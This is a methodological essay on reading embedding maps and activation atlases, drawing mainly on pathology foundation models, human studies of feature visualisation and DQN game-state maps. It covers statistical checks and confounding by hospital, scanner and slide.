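*Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) describes another approach, training a second network to turn activations back into images. Görgün and colleagues point out that when an image comes from a learned generator, viewers can't tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator. A generator trained on tissue might draw realistic nuclei even if the embedding contains no information about nuclei.

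A simple way to test an atlas is to run each synthetic image through the extractor again and measure how close its embedding is to the cell's average. If the match is poor, the image doesn't represent the cell. Even an image that matches well may be hard for people to understand. In the *VITAL* comparison, one older method produced images whose embeddings fell in the correct dog clusters, but it was hard to see a dog in them.

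### An atlas for a single feature

An ordinary atlas covers everything a layer responds to. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, map the reasons why a single feature responds or stays silent. For each image, they multiply every activation h_j in an earlier layer by the rate at which the chosen feature f rises with it:

S_j = h_j × ∂f/∂h_j

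Suppose three activations are 2, 1 and 4, and their rates are 0.5, −1 and 0. Multiplying each activation by its rate gives attributions of 1, −1 and 0. The first activation excites the feature, the second suppresses it by the same amount, and the third, though the largest, has no effect, so the feature stays at zero. An image with no relevant content would also leave the feature at zero, but its attributions would all be near zero.

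Hamblin and colleagues computed these vectors for 100,000 photographs and kept the 10,000 with the largest. The remaining steps follow the original method, except that the maps and averages use attributions instead of activations. Neighbours on this map affect the feature for similar reasons, even if they look different overall.

The calculation is especially simple for Sankaran's convolutional network. Its prediction of tumour content is f(x)·β, so the attribution of each embedding entry is that entry times its weight in β. A map of these products would leave out any difference between patches that doesn't affect the prediction.

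### Real and synthetic images as explanations

Before pathologists tested an atlas, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) studied whether synthetic images help people predict what a single channel responds to. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, they showed participants images that activated a channel of InceptionV1 very strongly or very weakly, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

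In the first experiment, ten participants were right 82 ± 4% of the time with synthetic examples, well above the 50% expected from guessing. With real photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline, they were right 92 ± 2% of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 participants, who were right 72 ± 4% of the time with synthetic examples and 91 ± 3% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people.

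Real examples have an advantage here, since the photographs in the question were also real. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations should mainly help us understand how networks process real inputs. That seems right for patch overlays too, since the points on the map are real patches.

One argument for synthetic images is that they separate what activates a channel from what merely appears alongside it. Photographs of dogs' eyes usually include the rest of the face, so it is hard to tell from them whether a channel needs the eyes or the rest of the face. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this by covering different parts of the same photograph with a square and asking participants which version activated the channel more strongly.

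Participants were right 68 ± 4% of the time with synthetic examples and 66% to 67% of the time with real photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture of real and synthetic images. Without examples, they were right 60 ± 3% of the time. Always choosing the version that left the main object visible would have scored 63%. Synthetic images therefore helped a little, but they had no measurable advantage over the other examples in identifying causes.

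Later work suggests that some of the high scores in the original task came from a shortcut. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) used a similar task on nine networks and found that neither larger models nor larger training sets made features easier to interpret. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task for two of these networks but replaced the strongly activating examples with ones from the middle of the range, which carry little information. Participants still scored 60.0% and 53.6%, apparently because the weakly activating examples let them rule out one answer.

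Real images kept their advantage when participants couldn't use this shortcut. In one condition, Borowski and colleagues showed a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones that could help rule out an answer. Participants still scored higher with real images (73 ± 4%) than with synthetic ones (65 ± 5%), though both scores were much lower.

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-way choice with harder tasks, such as clicking on the part of a new photograph where a feature responds. Participants saw a synthetic image, nine real ones and heatmaps of the responses, so we can't tell from the results which of these helped. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Across six networks, they were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, but their clicks were least accurate for it, scoring 71 against 86 for a conventionally trained network of similar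 size (50 is chance).

These studies concern single features and images chosen for extreme activations, whereas an atlas cell averages over many features and inputs. They leave open whether atlas images are useful, but they make real patches the baseline that atlas images should outperform.

### Four pathologists label an atlas

In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) had four pathologists label atlas images of tissue. They extracted features with UNI, a large network pretrained on pathology images, and put a simple classifier on top. One dataset had 100,000 patches from 86 colorectal cancer slides, in nine tissue classes such as fat, muscle and tumour. The other had tumour patches from up to eleven types of cancer.

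The researchers took a summary vector for each training patch from layer 14 of UNI's 24 layers and projected the vectors with t-SNE. They divided the projection into a 10 by 10 grid for the colorectal tissue and a 20 by 20 grid for the cancers, then averaged the vectors in each cell. For each cell, they generated an image by using 8,192 optimisation steps to minimise the squared distance between the image's vector and the cell's average.

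They chose layer 14 after inspecting all 24, as a compromise between well-separated classes and over-specialised detail. This is reasonable for a readable map, but the separation on the map partly results from the choice of layer.

The pathologists worked independently and gave each image one class or marked it as uncertain. Fleiss' κ measures their agreement beyond chance:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

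where A is the share of pairs of labels that agree and C is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. With nine equally common classes, C is 1/9, so a κ of 0.58 would mean that two pathologists agree on about 63% of images. With eleven classes, a κ of 0.11 would mean about 19%.

For the cancers, Gustav and colleagues also merged the adenocarcinomas, which arise from gland-forming tissue, into one category.

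| Atlas | Categories | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|
| Colorectal tissue | 9 | 0.58 |
| Five cancer types, adenocarcinomas merged | 4 | 0.82 |
| Five cancer types | 5 | 0.59 |
| Eight cancer types, adenocarcinomas merged | 4 | 0.30 |
| Eleven cancer types, adenocarcinomas merged | 7 | 0.37 |
| Eleven cancer types | 11 | 0.11 |

The two κ values contrasted in the abstract, 0.82 for coarse cancer groups and 0.11 for subtypes, come from different sets of cancers. Finer labels reduce κ from 0.82 to 0.59 in the set of five cancer types and from 0.37 to 0.11 in the set of eleven. The number of categories doesn't fully explain the differences in κ either, since two of the atlases have four categories each and differ by 0.52.

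### Ambiguous tissue or unclear images

Gustav and colleagues observe that pathologists also agree less on real images of the harder classes. They conclude that the ambiguity reflects "intrinsic pathological complexity rather than visualization artifacts". The first part of that conclusion, that the pathology itself is complex, has some support. The two atlas labellings for five cancer types differ only in whether they count colon and rectal adenocarcinomas as one category, and these two cancers look much alike on real slides as well.

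The second half doesn't follow, because agreement could still be lower for the harder tissue even if the synthetic images reduced it everywhere. If they halved it, for example, values of 0.80 and 0.40 on real patches would become 0.40 and 0.20.

The study's other experiment shows a loss of this kind. Gustav and colleagues made class visualisations, which are synthetic images optimised to raise the classifier's score for one class. These involved no map or averaging. For the nine colorectal classes, agreement was 0.75 on real patches but only 0.31 on class visualisations. The classes and the pathologists were the same, so the difficulty of the tissue can't explain the drop.

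The atlas reached an agreement of 0.58, higher than the class visualisations but lower than real patches. This comparison is harder to interpret because a cell can contain several classes, and the atlas may not show them in the same proportions. For the cancer types, the paper plots the agreement on real patches in a bar chart without printing the values, so it is hard to tell how much of the low atlas agreement comes from the tissue.

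The classifier assigned 86% of patches to the correct one of the eleven cancer types, so UNI's final output separates the types quite well, though possibly by something less relevant than tumour structure, such as staining. The pathologists' κ of 0.11 therefore doesn't show that the network distinguishes these cancers as poorly as people do. The differences between types may develop after layer 14, be lost in the averaging or inversion, or depend on details that pathologists don't use.

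Gustav and colleagues also labelled each atlas cell automatically, using attributions from the real activations. For the colorectal atlas, these labels agreed with the pathologists about as well as the pathologists agreed with one another. The automatic labels don't depend on the synthetic images, so this agreement suggests that the images preserved at least some of the information about tissue in each cell. For the finer cancer labels, the automatic method did less well on the same comparison.

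To find where the loss occurs, pathologists could label three pictures for each cell, in random order: a real patch close to the cell's average, an image inverted from that patch's activations, and the usual image inverted from the cell's average activations. A drop in agreement from the first picture to the second would come from the inversion, and a further drop to the third would come from the averaging. Low agreement on the real patches would suggest that the tissue itself is hard to label. Each inversion should also be repeated from several random starting images, since Gustav and colleagues leave the effect of the starting image to future work.

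## Reading the patches together with a response label

The pictures on a map can show what the patches in a region have in common, but not whether they come from patients who lived longer. To find out, researchers colour the map by a response label. The colours and pictures sometimes change in the same direction only because the label influenced the embedding or came from the same pixels as the pictures, so their agreement is not always strong evidence.

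### Ways to add the label

A figure can show the same map in two panels, one with shaded dots and one with patches, as Sankaran's does for the breast cancer data. The dots show the label of every patch, including those without a thumbnail, but readers have to match positions between the panels by eye. That works for broad regions, but not for finding the dot that belongs to a particular thumbnail. Both panels should have the same axis limits, and numbering the dots that have thumbnails makes them easy to match to their thumbnails.

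A coloured frame around each patch can show its label, as in Ting's map of galaxies. The 2015 paper on DQN, a neural network that learns to play Atari games, included a t-SNE map of Space Invaders screens, with orange frames around screens from human play and blue frames around screens from the network's own play. Frames work well for a few categories, but for a continuous label such as tumour content, readers have to compare shades on thin borders around colourful thumbnails.

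Another option is to show only patches with very high or very low labels. This makes differences easy to see, but also makes weak relationships look strong. Suppose the label and cell density both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3. The highest 5% of labels average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, and the lowest 5% average the same distance below it. The average cell densities of these two groups differ by 0.3 × 4.12 ≈ 1.24 standard deviations, which is easy to spot in thumbnails, although the label accounts for only 9% of the variance in density.

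The colour scale can mislead too. A patch with 1,000 tumour cells and one immune cell has a *y* of 6.9. If most patches score between −2 and 2, a scale that extends to 6.9 gives them all similar shades. Capping the scale at, say, ±3 avoids this, as long as the caption mentions the cap.

### What the pictures add to the breast cancer map

The response label *y* measures the balance between tumour and immune cells, but not the number of cells. A patch with 300 tumour cells and 100 immune cells scores 1.1, and so does one with 30 and 10. Their dots have the same shade, but their thumbnails show that one patch is crowded and the other mostly empty. The label also combines all types of immune cell, while the thumbnails give each type its own colour. Sankaran reads cell density and cell diversity from the thumbnails.

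| Extractor | Training used *y* | From tumour-rich to immune-rich | Other differences Sankaran describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Yes | Top left to bottom right | Fewer cells at the top right |
| Variational autoencoder | No | Top right to bottom left | Fewer cells at the upper left, more cell types at the lower right |
| Random convolutional features | No | Along the horizontal axis | None |

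The compass directions themselves mean nothing, since the maps could be rotated. What matters is which properties change together. On the convolutional network's map, cell density changes roughly at right angles to tumour content. This may be a by-product of learning *y*, which we can write as

y = log(tumour cells) − log(immune cells)

A network that estimates the two logarithms separately can subtract one from the other to get *y*. The sum of the logarithms rises with the total number of cells, so the same two features would also separate crowded patches from sparse ones.

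On the autoencoder's map, patches with few cells are opposite patches with many cell types. These could be two ends of one property, because a patch with few cells has less room for different types. Thumbnails can't settle this, but the cell maps can. An analyst could count the cells in each patch and calculate the diversity as

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

where p_k is the share of cells in category k. H is 0 if all cells belong to one category, and about 1.95 if all seven are equally common. Colouring the map by cell count and then by H would test both readings. Comparing H among patches with similar counts would show whether diversity varies independently.

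### Why training on the label produces a gradient

The convolutional network learned to predict *y*, so a gradient in *y* on its map is expected. Training can impose much more structure than this. *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (2024) found that, across a variety of datasets and networks, the last-layer features collapsed onto as many principal components as there were targets. With one target, the features collapse onto a single line aligned with the output weights β.

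For example, suppose β = (3, 4) and two patches have labels of 5 and 10. After a complete collapse, their embeddings would be (0.6, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.6), since 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 and the second patch has twice the label. All other patches would lie on the same line, in order of their labels. The first PCA axis would be the label, and the second would show any small differences that remained.

Using an earlier layer may not avoid the problem. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) extends the idea beyond the last layer and suggests that a linear formula should be enough to predict the target from any collapsed layer. The 2024 analysis also showed that collapse does not occur without regularisation, the penalty on large weights that many training procedures include. The map from Sankaran's network still showed differences in cell density away from the tumour gradient, so the network had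 not collapsed completely, at least for held-out patches.

A network can produce an equally clean gradient for meaningless labels. Suppose we shuffle *y* among the training patches, so each patch has the tumour content of some other patch. A large enough network can memorise these labels, so that

f(x_i)·β = y′_i

for every training patch i, where y′_i is its shuffled label. Along the direction β, the training patches are now in perfect order of a label that has nothing to do with them. If the features have also collapsed, PCA makes this direction the horizontal axis.

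*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) describes such an experiment with classes instead of a continuous label. The researchers randomly labelled the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Large networks still reached zero training error, and the features of the ten random classes were as far apart as possible. *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) found that a network takes longer to separate randomly labelled images and, after adjusting for the size of its weights, leaves a much smaller margin between the classes. A t-SNE map would not show the smaller margin, because the width of the gaps between its clusters has no meaning.

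If the labels were completely random, viewers could tell from the thumbnails, because each cluster would contain unrelated pictures. Overfitting is harder to notice when the label has a real but weak relationship to the images. An overfitted network then sorts the training patches far more neatly than it could sort new ones, and viewers who look for the trend in the thumbnails will find some of it.

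Held-out patches solve this problem, because the network cannot have memorised their labels. If the training labels were shuffled, the positions of held-out patches would match their labels only by chance. The held-out patches must also come from different patients, as Sankaran's do.

A network trained on random labels can still produce a map of held-out patches that contains real structure. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that such networks learn properties of the images, and that this can speed up later training on another task. The map of such a network might group similar tissue and even show a tumour gradient, but that gradient would come from the images, not the labels.

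### When the label comes from the picture

The autoencoder's tumour gradient is stronger evidence than the convolutional network's, because the autoencoder never received *y*. But the form of the input favoured this gradient. Replacing tumour cells with immune cells changes many pixels in several of the input's seven layers, so an autoencoder has to encode the change. With ordinary photographs of stained tissue as input, the strongest gradient might have been in colour or brightness.

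The match between Sankaran's two panels is weaker evidence than it seems, because *y* and the colours in the thumbnails come from the same cell categories. A patch with a low *y* has more immune cells than tumour cells, and its thumbnail shows this. If we scattered the patches over the plane at random, each thumbnail would still agree with its dot, but there would be no gradient. The evidence about the embedding is therefore that patches with similar *y* are close together, which the shaded dots show on their own.

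The agreement would be more informative if the label came from a separate measurement, such as the patient's survival or a pathologist's assessment of another slice of the same tumour.

### When the label belongs to the patient

Survival has only one value per patient. If we copy it to all 16 patches from each of the nine held-out patients, we get 144 coloured dots but still nine outcomes. Patches from the same tumour tend to look alike and land close together, so regions of one colour can appear even if survival is unrelated to the tissue.

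A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much information the patches contain. With n patches, m from each patient, and a correlation of r between patches from the same patient, the effective number of independent patches is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If r is 0.5, the 144 patches count as about 17. If r is 1, they count as nine.

Adding more patches per patient hardly helps. With 100 patches from each of the nine patients and the same r, the effective number rises only from 17 to about 18.

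### Checking a gradient with numbers

To measure a gradient, we can try to predict the label from the patches' positions. The usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(y_i − ŷ_i)² / Σ(y_i − ȳ)²

where ŷ_i is the prediction for patch i and ȳ is the average label. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average. To keep patients separate, we fit the prediction formula on eight of the nine held-out patients, test it on the ninth, and repeat this for each patient. A linear formula is suitable for PCA coordinates. On a t-SNE or UMAP map, where directions have no fixed meaning, we can use the average label of the nearest patches from other patients.

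It is worth doing this for both the full embedding and the two coordinates:

| Full embedding | Two coordinates | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High R² | High R² | The map shows a relationship that exists in the embedding |
| High R² | Low R² | The relationship exists, but the map leaves most of it out |
| Low R² | High R² | The formula for the full embedding has overfitted, or the two scores differ by chance |
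| Low R² | Low R² | There is little evidence of a relationship that carries over to new patients |

Overfitting is a real possibility with 64 features and eight patients. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, reduces it.

A high score should also be compared with a simple baseline. In Sankaran's comparison, the full set of learned features usually outperformed a ridge regression on the pixel shares of the seven cell categories. Repeating the comparison with only the two plotted coordinates would show whether the map keeps this advantage. If the pixel shares reached an R² of 0.8 and the coordinates 0.6, the map would be less informative about *y* than the seven percentages.

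An untrained extractor is a good second baseline. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, made t-SNE maps of cat and car photographs from the features of a small network before and after training. The classes look thoroughly mixed on the first map and form two clumps on the second. However, Birchfield found that a photograph's nearest neighbour on the map had the same label about 62% of the time before training and 78% after. If the classes are equally common, guessing would give 50%, so 12 of the 28 percentage points above chance were there before training, which we would have missed by looking only at the maps.

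The last check is to shuffle the labels many times and count how often the score is at least as high as the real one. If this happens in 19 of 999 shuffles, the p-value is (19 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 2%. Each patient's labels should move together. For survival, we would swap outcomes between patients. For *y*, we would move all 16 labels from one patient to another patient's patches, in the same spatial order. Shuffling labels patch by patch would break up the similarity within each tumour and make almost any gradient look significant.

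Shuffling whole patients also shows how limited the evidence from nine patients is. If four of them died early and five did not, there are only 126 ways to assign the outcomes, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/126, or about 0.8%.

Bannier (2026) ran a large check of this kind in *HistoAtlas*, measuring 38 features, such as the density of immune cells, on 6,745 slides from 21 types of cancer and comparing them with molecular data such as gene activity. Of 487,638 correlations, 18.2% were significant after correction for the number of tests. When Bannier shuffled the molecular labels within each cancer type, 100 times, no correlations were significant. Shuffling within types matters because cancer types differ in both appearance and gene activity, and shuffling across types would have removed those differences too.

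Bannier concludes that the 18.2% reflects "genuine biological signal rather than statistical artifact". The shuffles make chance an unlikely explanation, but they can't show that the signal is biological. Hospitals prepare slides differently and treat different patients, and shuffling also breaks any link that arises from those differences. The significant correlations were also often weak, with a median strength of 0.18, which corresponds to about 3% of the variance in ranks.

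### Game screens coloured by predicted value

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, used a map to study how DQN plays three Atari games. They recorded the 512 activations of the last hidden layer at 120,000 moments of play, reduced them to 50 principal components, and projected these with t-SNE. They coloured the points by value, which is the network's prediction of future reward. Clicking a point opens the game screen and a saliency map that highlights the pixels with the most influence on the prediction.

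The network calculates the value from the same 512 activations that determine the map, so moments with similar activations tend to have similar values. Holding out some of the games would not remove this circularity. The colours show the reward the network predicts, which may differ from the reward it eventually gets.

The maps became more informative when Zahavy and colleagues coloured them by properties of the game. For Pacman, they coloured the map by the number of bricks left to eat and added example screens from each cluster. Screens in the same cluster had similar patterns of bricks and showed the player in the same area. This suggested that the network collects the four bonus bricks in a fixed order, and a histogram of the collection times confirmed it. The histogram is good evidence because it doesn't depend on the map.

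They also found clusters where the predicted value did not match what the screen showed. A bonus box in Pacman is worth 100 points, but screens with a visible box had relatively low predicted values. The value colours alone would not have revealed this mismatch. Zahavy and colleagues attribute it to the training procedure, which cut every reward above 1 down to 1, so the agent got no more reward for the box than for a brick.

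In Seaquest, a submarine game, screens with a rescued diver on board formed their own clusters, although the diver did not raise the predicted value. The diver did affect play, because the network had learned not to surface fully for oxygen without one. An embedding can therefore contain information that matters for behaviour but isn't reflected in the chosen response label.

Zahavy and colleagues also grouped the moments automatically and compared the result with 10,000 random groupings. No random grouping scored better on their measures, which included how well a simplified model of the game reproduced the predicted values. This is an easy test to pass, because successive screens are nearly identical and any grouping that keeps them together has a large advantage over a random one. The grouping also used the predicted value as a third input, alongside the two map coordinates, so some agreement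 with the values was built in. Groups based only on the time since the start of the game would have been a tougher comparison.

The saliency maps also suggested that the network based its predictions partly on the digits of the score. In Breakout, the second level looks just like the first except for the score, so relying on the score might explain why the network did poorly there. Zahavy and colleagues suggest training a network without the score pixels to test this.

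### Lung cancer clusters and survival

In *Mapping the landscape of histomorphological cancer phenotypes using self-supervised learning*, Claudio Quiros, Coudray and colleagues (2022) avoided much of this circularity by training their extractor without labels. They applied it to slides from 452 patients with lung adenocarcinoma, a common lung cancer, and kept about 411,000 tiles. They grouped the tiles into 46 clusters by nearest neighbours in the 128-number embeddings, so the clusters did not depend on the UMAP coordinates.

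Three pathologists examined 100 random tiles from each cluster, and the researchers coloured the UMAP by their consensus. Tiles with cancer cells were mostly on the left and normal lung at the bottom right, which the paper describes as a "clear separation". However, the pathologists saw only 4,600 tiles, about 1% of the 411,000. The researchers copied each cluster's label to all its tiles, so the colour cannot vary within a cluster even if the tiles do. The map still shows which clusters are neighbours, but for that purpose it contains only 46 labels, one per cluster.

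For survival, Claudio Quiros and colleagues went back to whole patients. They calculated the share of each patient's tissue that belonged to each cluster, w_1 to w_46, and used these shares in a Cox model:

h(t | w) = h₀(t) exp(b_1 w_1 + … + b_46 w_46)

Here h is the patient's risk of dying at time t, given survival until then, h₀ is a baseline risk, and each weight b shows how a cluster affects that risk. If one cluster has a weight of 2 and another a weight of 0, a patient with 30 percentage points more tissue in the first and 30 fewer in the second has exp(2 × 0.3) ≈ 1.8 times the risk of an otherwise identical patient.

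Accuracy here is the concordance index, the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model gives a higher risk to the one who dies first. Guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.60 in cross-validation and 0.65 on 276 patients from New York University, so its predictions are useful but far from precise. It scored higher, 0.74, at predicting recurrence, but that figure comes only from cross-validation on the New York patients.

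The researchers then compared tiles from the clusters that the fitted models linked to the highest and lowest risks. For recurrence, the high-risk clusters contained solid tumour growth with few immune cells, while the low-risk clusters had inflamed tissue and less aggressive growth. This agrees with existing knowledge, since pathologists already grade these tumours by growth pattern. A model based only on that grade would be a useful baseline for testing whether the clusters add any information.

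Claudio Quiros and colleagues also correlated the cluster shares with measures of immune activity, which were available only for whole slides or patients. They expect the correlations to be even higher with a label for each tile. But the correlations could also be lower, because averaging over a patient removes much of the noise in single tiles.

### Glioblastoma patterns and survival

In *Explainable histomorphology-based survival prediction of glioblastoma, IDH-wildtype*, Redlich, Feuerhake and colleagues (2026) criticize looking for survival patterns on a projection. They point out that patches can be close on the projection without looking alike, and that clusters depend heavily on the settings. Adjusting the settings until the clusters look meaningful can introduce bias, as can searching by eye for differences between patients who lived longer and those who didn't.

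Their alternative starts with data from 720 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, at three German hospitals. They trained a model to distinguish patients who died within 180 days from those who survived at least 360. The model scores each tile for its association with shorter or longer survival, then combines the scores across the whole slide. They sampled 600,000 tiles, favouring those with extreme scores.

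They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each tile's embedding as a combination of a few patterns from a large set, here eight from 7,680. They selected the 24 patterns that differed most between tiles linked to shorter and longer survival, and showed three neuropathologists 35 example tiles per pattern from each hospital. The neuropathologists agreed on what 13 patterns showed, and for another five they disagreed only about how densely the tumour cells were packed.

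Dead tissue and bleeding were associated with shorter survival, as expected. Dense tumour tissue was associated with longer survival, which is surprising because densely packed cells are a bad sign in many other cancers.

How much weight these findings deserve depends partly on how well the model predicts survival. It ranked a random longer-surviving patient above a random shorter-surviving one 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figures were 73% and 72% at two hospitals but 44% at the third. Redlich and colleagues suggest that differences in slide preparation may explain the difference.

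Most of the 24 patterns had the same association with survival at all three hospitals, but these associations come from the model's scores and not directly from the patients' survival. A tile's score depends only on its embedding, so similar tiles get similar scores wherever they come from. The patterns would therefore look consistent even at a hospital where they had nothing to do with survival. A better test would be to calculate how much of each pattern every patient has and compare that with actual survival at each hospital separately.

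Surgery might also explain the link between dense tumour tissue and longer survival. Patients tend to live longer when surgeons remove more of the tumour, and a larger operation could also provide more dense tumour tissue for the slide. Redlich and colleagues found that the model's predictions were still associated with survival after adjusting for age, sex and a genetic marker, but they did not adjust for the extent of surgery. They recommend comparing patients who had similar operations.

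## When the map follows the hospital or the scanner

Differences in slide preparation may explain why the glioblastoma model failed at one of its three hospitals. They can also make a patch overlay look as if the extractor had learned something about disease. Suppose two hospitals contribute 100 patches each, and 80 of the first hospital's patches are malignant but only 20 of the second's. An extractor that responds only to the hospitals' stains will produce two clusters, one 80% malignant and the other 20%. The extractor looks like a fairly good cancer detector if we colour the map by diagnosis, but colouring it by hospital shows that each cluster comes from a single hospital.

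The hospital is a confounder here because it is unrelated to the question but shapes the embedding and may correlate with the response label. Its effect may not be visible in the thumbnails, because the malignant patches in the first cluster do look malignant.

### One layout, two colourings

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, drew such pairs of maps for pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on tissue images and used as general feature extractors. They evaluated ten of these models on 2,000 patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection. The patches covered five cancer types and five medical centres, with each cancer type drawn from at least three centres. They used t-SNE to position the patches without either label, then coloured the same positions by cancer type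 in one map and by centre in the other.

The cancer types formed loose clusters, while the centres generally formed clearer ones. For a model called Phikon-v2, the centres separated almost perfectly. A logistic regression on its full embeddings identified the correct centre for 99.3% of patches and the correct cancer type for 83.0%. (The paper describes five-fold cross-validation but doesn't mention keeping the ten patches from each slide together. If the folds split them up, recognising the slide would have been enough to identify the centre.)

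### The robustness index

Because t-SNE can exaggerate clusters, de Jong and colleagues also measured the effect in the full embeddings. For each patch, they found the k = 50 nearest neighbours and calculated

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

with both counts summed over all patches. If a patch has five neighbours, of which three share its cancer type and four share its centre, its counts give 3/4 = 0.75.

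Virchow2 had the highest index, 1.2, and was the only model above 1. Phikon-v2 had 0.74, lower than the 0.84 of its predecessor, Phikon.

An index of 1 is hard to interpret. If the embeddings were random, 21% of neighbours would share a patch's cancer type and 21% would share its centre, so the index would be 1. It would also be 1 if the patches formed 20 tight groups, one for each available combination of cancer type and centre, because every neighbour would then share both.

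On De Jong and colleagues' data, the index would reach only about 4 for an extractor that organised patches entirely by biology and ignored the centre, because a quarter of the neighbours would still come from the same centre by chance. De Jong and colleagues write that it would approach infinity. Virchow2's 1.2 is therefore closer to the ideal than their description suggests, but still far from it.

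They also traced wrong predictions back to the centres. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a patch the most common cancer type among its neighbours, so when it is wrong, we can check which neighbours caused the error. The breast and colon cancer patches came from all five centres, so one in five of these neighbours should share the patch's centre if the centre doesn't matter. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. A colon cancer patch could be classified as breast cancer because it resembled breast cancer patches from the same centre.

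### Two later measures

PathoROB, a later benchmark, has an index with the same name but a different formula. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that helped develop it, the benchmark covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. All 20 models tested had robustness deficits, and the hospital could be predicted from their features with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a model trained on these features confidently labelled a malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue.

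Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, set out the new formula. It ignores neighbours that match a patch on both class and centre, or on neither, because they can't show which of the two matters more. It also excludes neighbours from the same slide. The index is

SO / (SO + OS)

where SO counts neighbours with the same class from another centre, and OS counts neighbours with another class from the same centre. In the example with five neighbours, suppose two match on both, one matches only on cancer type, and two match only on centre. The old index is 0.75 and the new one is 1/(1 + 2) ≈ 0.33. The new index runs from 0 to 1, with equal counts at 0.5, so its values can't be compared with those of de Jong and colleagues.

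Grisi and colleagues found that this index can leave out most of the data, because patches with no SO or OS neighbours among their k nearest contribute nothing. On Camelyon, a dataset of lymph-node tissue with and without breast cancer metastases, only 10% to 46% of patches contributed to the index, depending on the model. Two models could therefore get their scores from largely different patches. The index also doesn't account for how close the neighbours are, and it gives one number per model instead of one per patch.

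Their alternative, the cross-confounder robustness margin (CRoMa), searches as far as necessary to find each patch's five nearest SO neighbours and five nearest OS neighbours. If the average distances to these two groups are d_SO and d_OS, the patch's margin is

(d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

For distances of 0.3 and 0.2, the margin is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Patches of another class from the same centre are then 1.5 times as far away as patches of the same class from other centres. A negative margin means the patches from the same centre are closer.

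| Measure | Data | Balance point | Phikon-v2 | Virchow2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Jong and colleagues' index | Five cancer types from TCGA | 1 | 0.74 | 1.2 |
| PathoROB index | Camelyon | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| Median CRoMa | Camelyon | 0 | −0.21 | 0.20 |

The margin ranks models much as the PathoROB index does, so it adds little if we only want to choose the best one, but it also gives a value for every patch. Virchow2 and another model, CONCH, both had a median margin of 0.20, but 13% of patches had a margin of zero or less with Virchow2 and 23% with CONCH. We could colour the patches on an overlay by their margins to see where the hospital has more influence than the tissue.

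All of these measures need a label for the confounder, so they can't detect an unrecorded change of dye. A centre label combines the effects of staining, scanning and tissue preparation.

### Slides from the same hospital

Restricting a map to one hospital doesn't remove every source effect. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) used patches from nine prostate biopsies, each from a different patient at the same institution. Across seven models, a classifier identified the correct slide for 81% to 90% of patches, compared with 11% by guessing. On average, more than half of a patch's 50 nearest neighbours came from its own slide.

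This is partly legitimate, since tumours differ between patients. But nearest-neighbour classifiers graded cancer 20 to 27 percentage points more accurately when they could learn from other patches on the same slide than when they had to learn from other slides. A cluster that looks like a grade of cancer may therefore be one patient's biopsy, which we can check by colouring the map by slide.

### Fine-tuning against the scanner

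Researchers have also tried to remove these effects from the extractors. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, fine-tuned ten models and raised their average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. They show the change for Phikon-v2 on PCA maps of Camelyon patches from five Dutch centres, coloured by centre and by whether the patch contains metastasis.

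Before fine-tuning, the three centres that used the same model of scanner formed a single cloud, while the other two, each with a different scanner, formed their own clusters. The apparent hospital effect may therefore be largely a scanner effect, and colouring the map by scanner would make this easier to see. After fine-tuning, the centres mixed and the metastases separated from normal tissue.

Filiot and colleagues confirmed this by clustering the patches on their full embeddings and comparing the clusters with each label. They used the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. After fine-tuning, agreement with the centre fell from 0.46 to 0.01, and agreement with metastasis rose from 0.00 to 0.67. The fine-tuning used no data from these five centres, so the improvement didn't depend on having seen images from their scanners. The older Phikon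 model improved less, from 0.01 to 0.24 on Camelyon.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that, as of September 2026, the preprint by Filiot and colleagues did not explain the training method, and it presents a fully documented alternative called SPECTRA. SPECTRA uses tissue prepared with 13 staining protocols and digitised on seven scanners. Given a patch, the model is trained to pick out the same spot under another stain or scanner from among hundreds of patches of other spots. This training raised the PathoROB index by 0.05 to 0.37 in all seven models tested. These gains somewhat overstate the improvement because the researchers also used PathoROB to choose which version of each model to keep.

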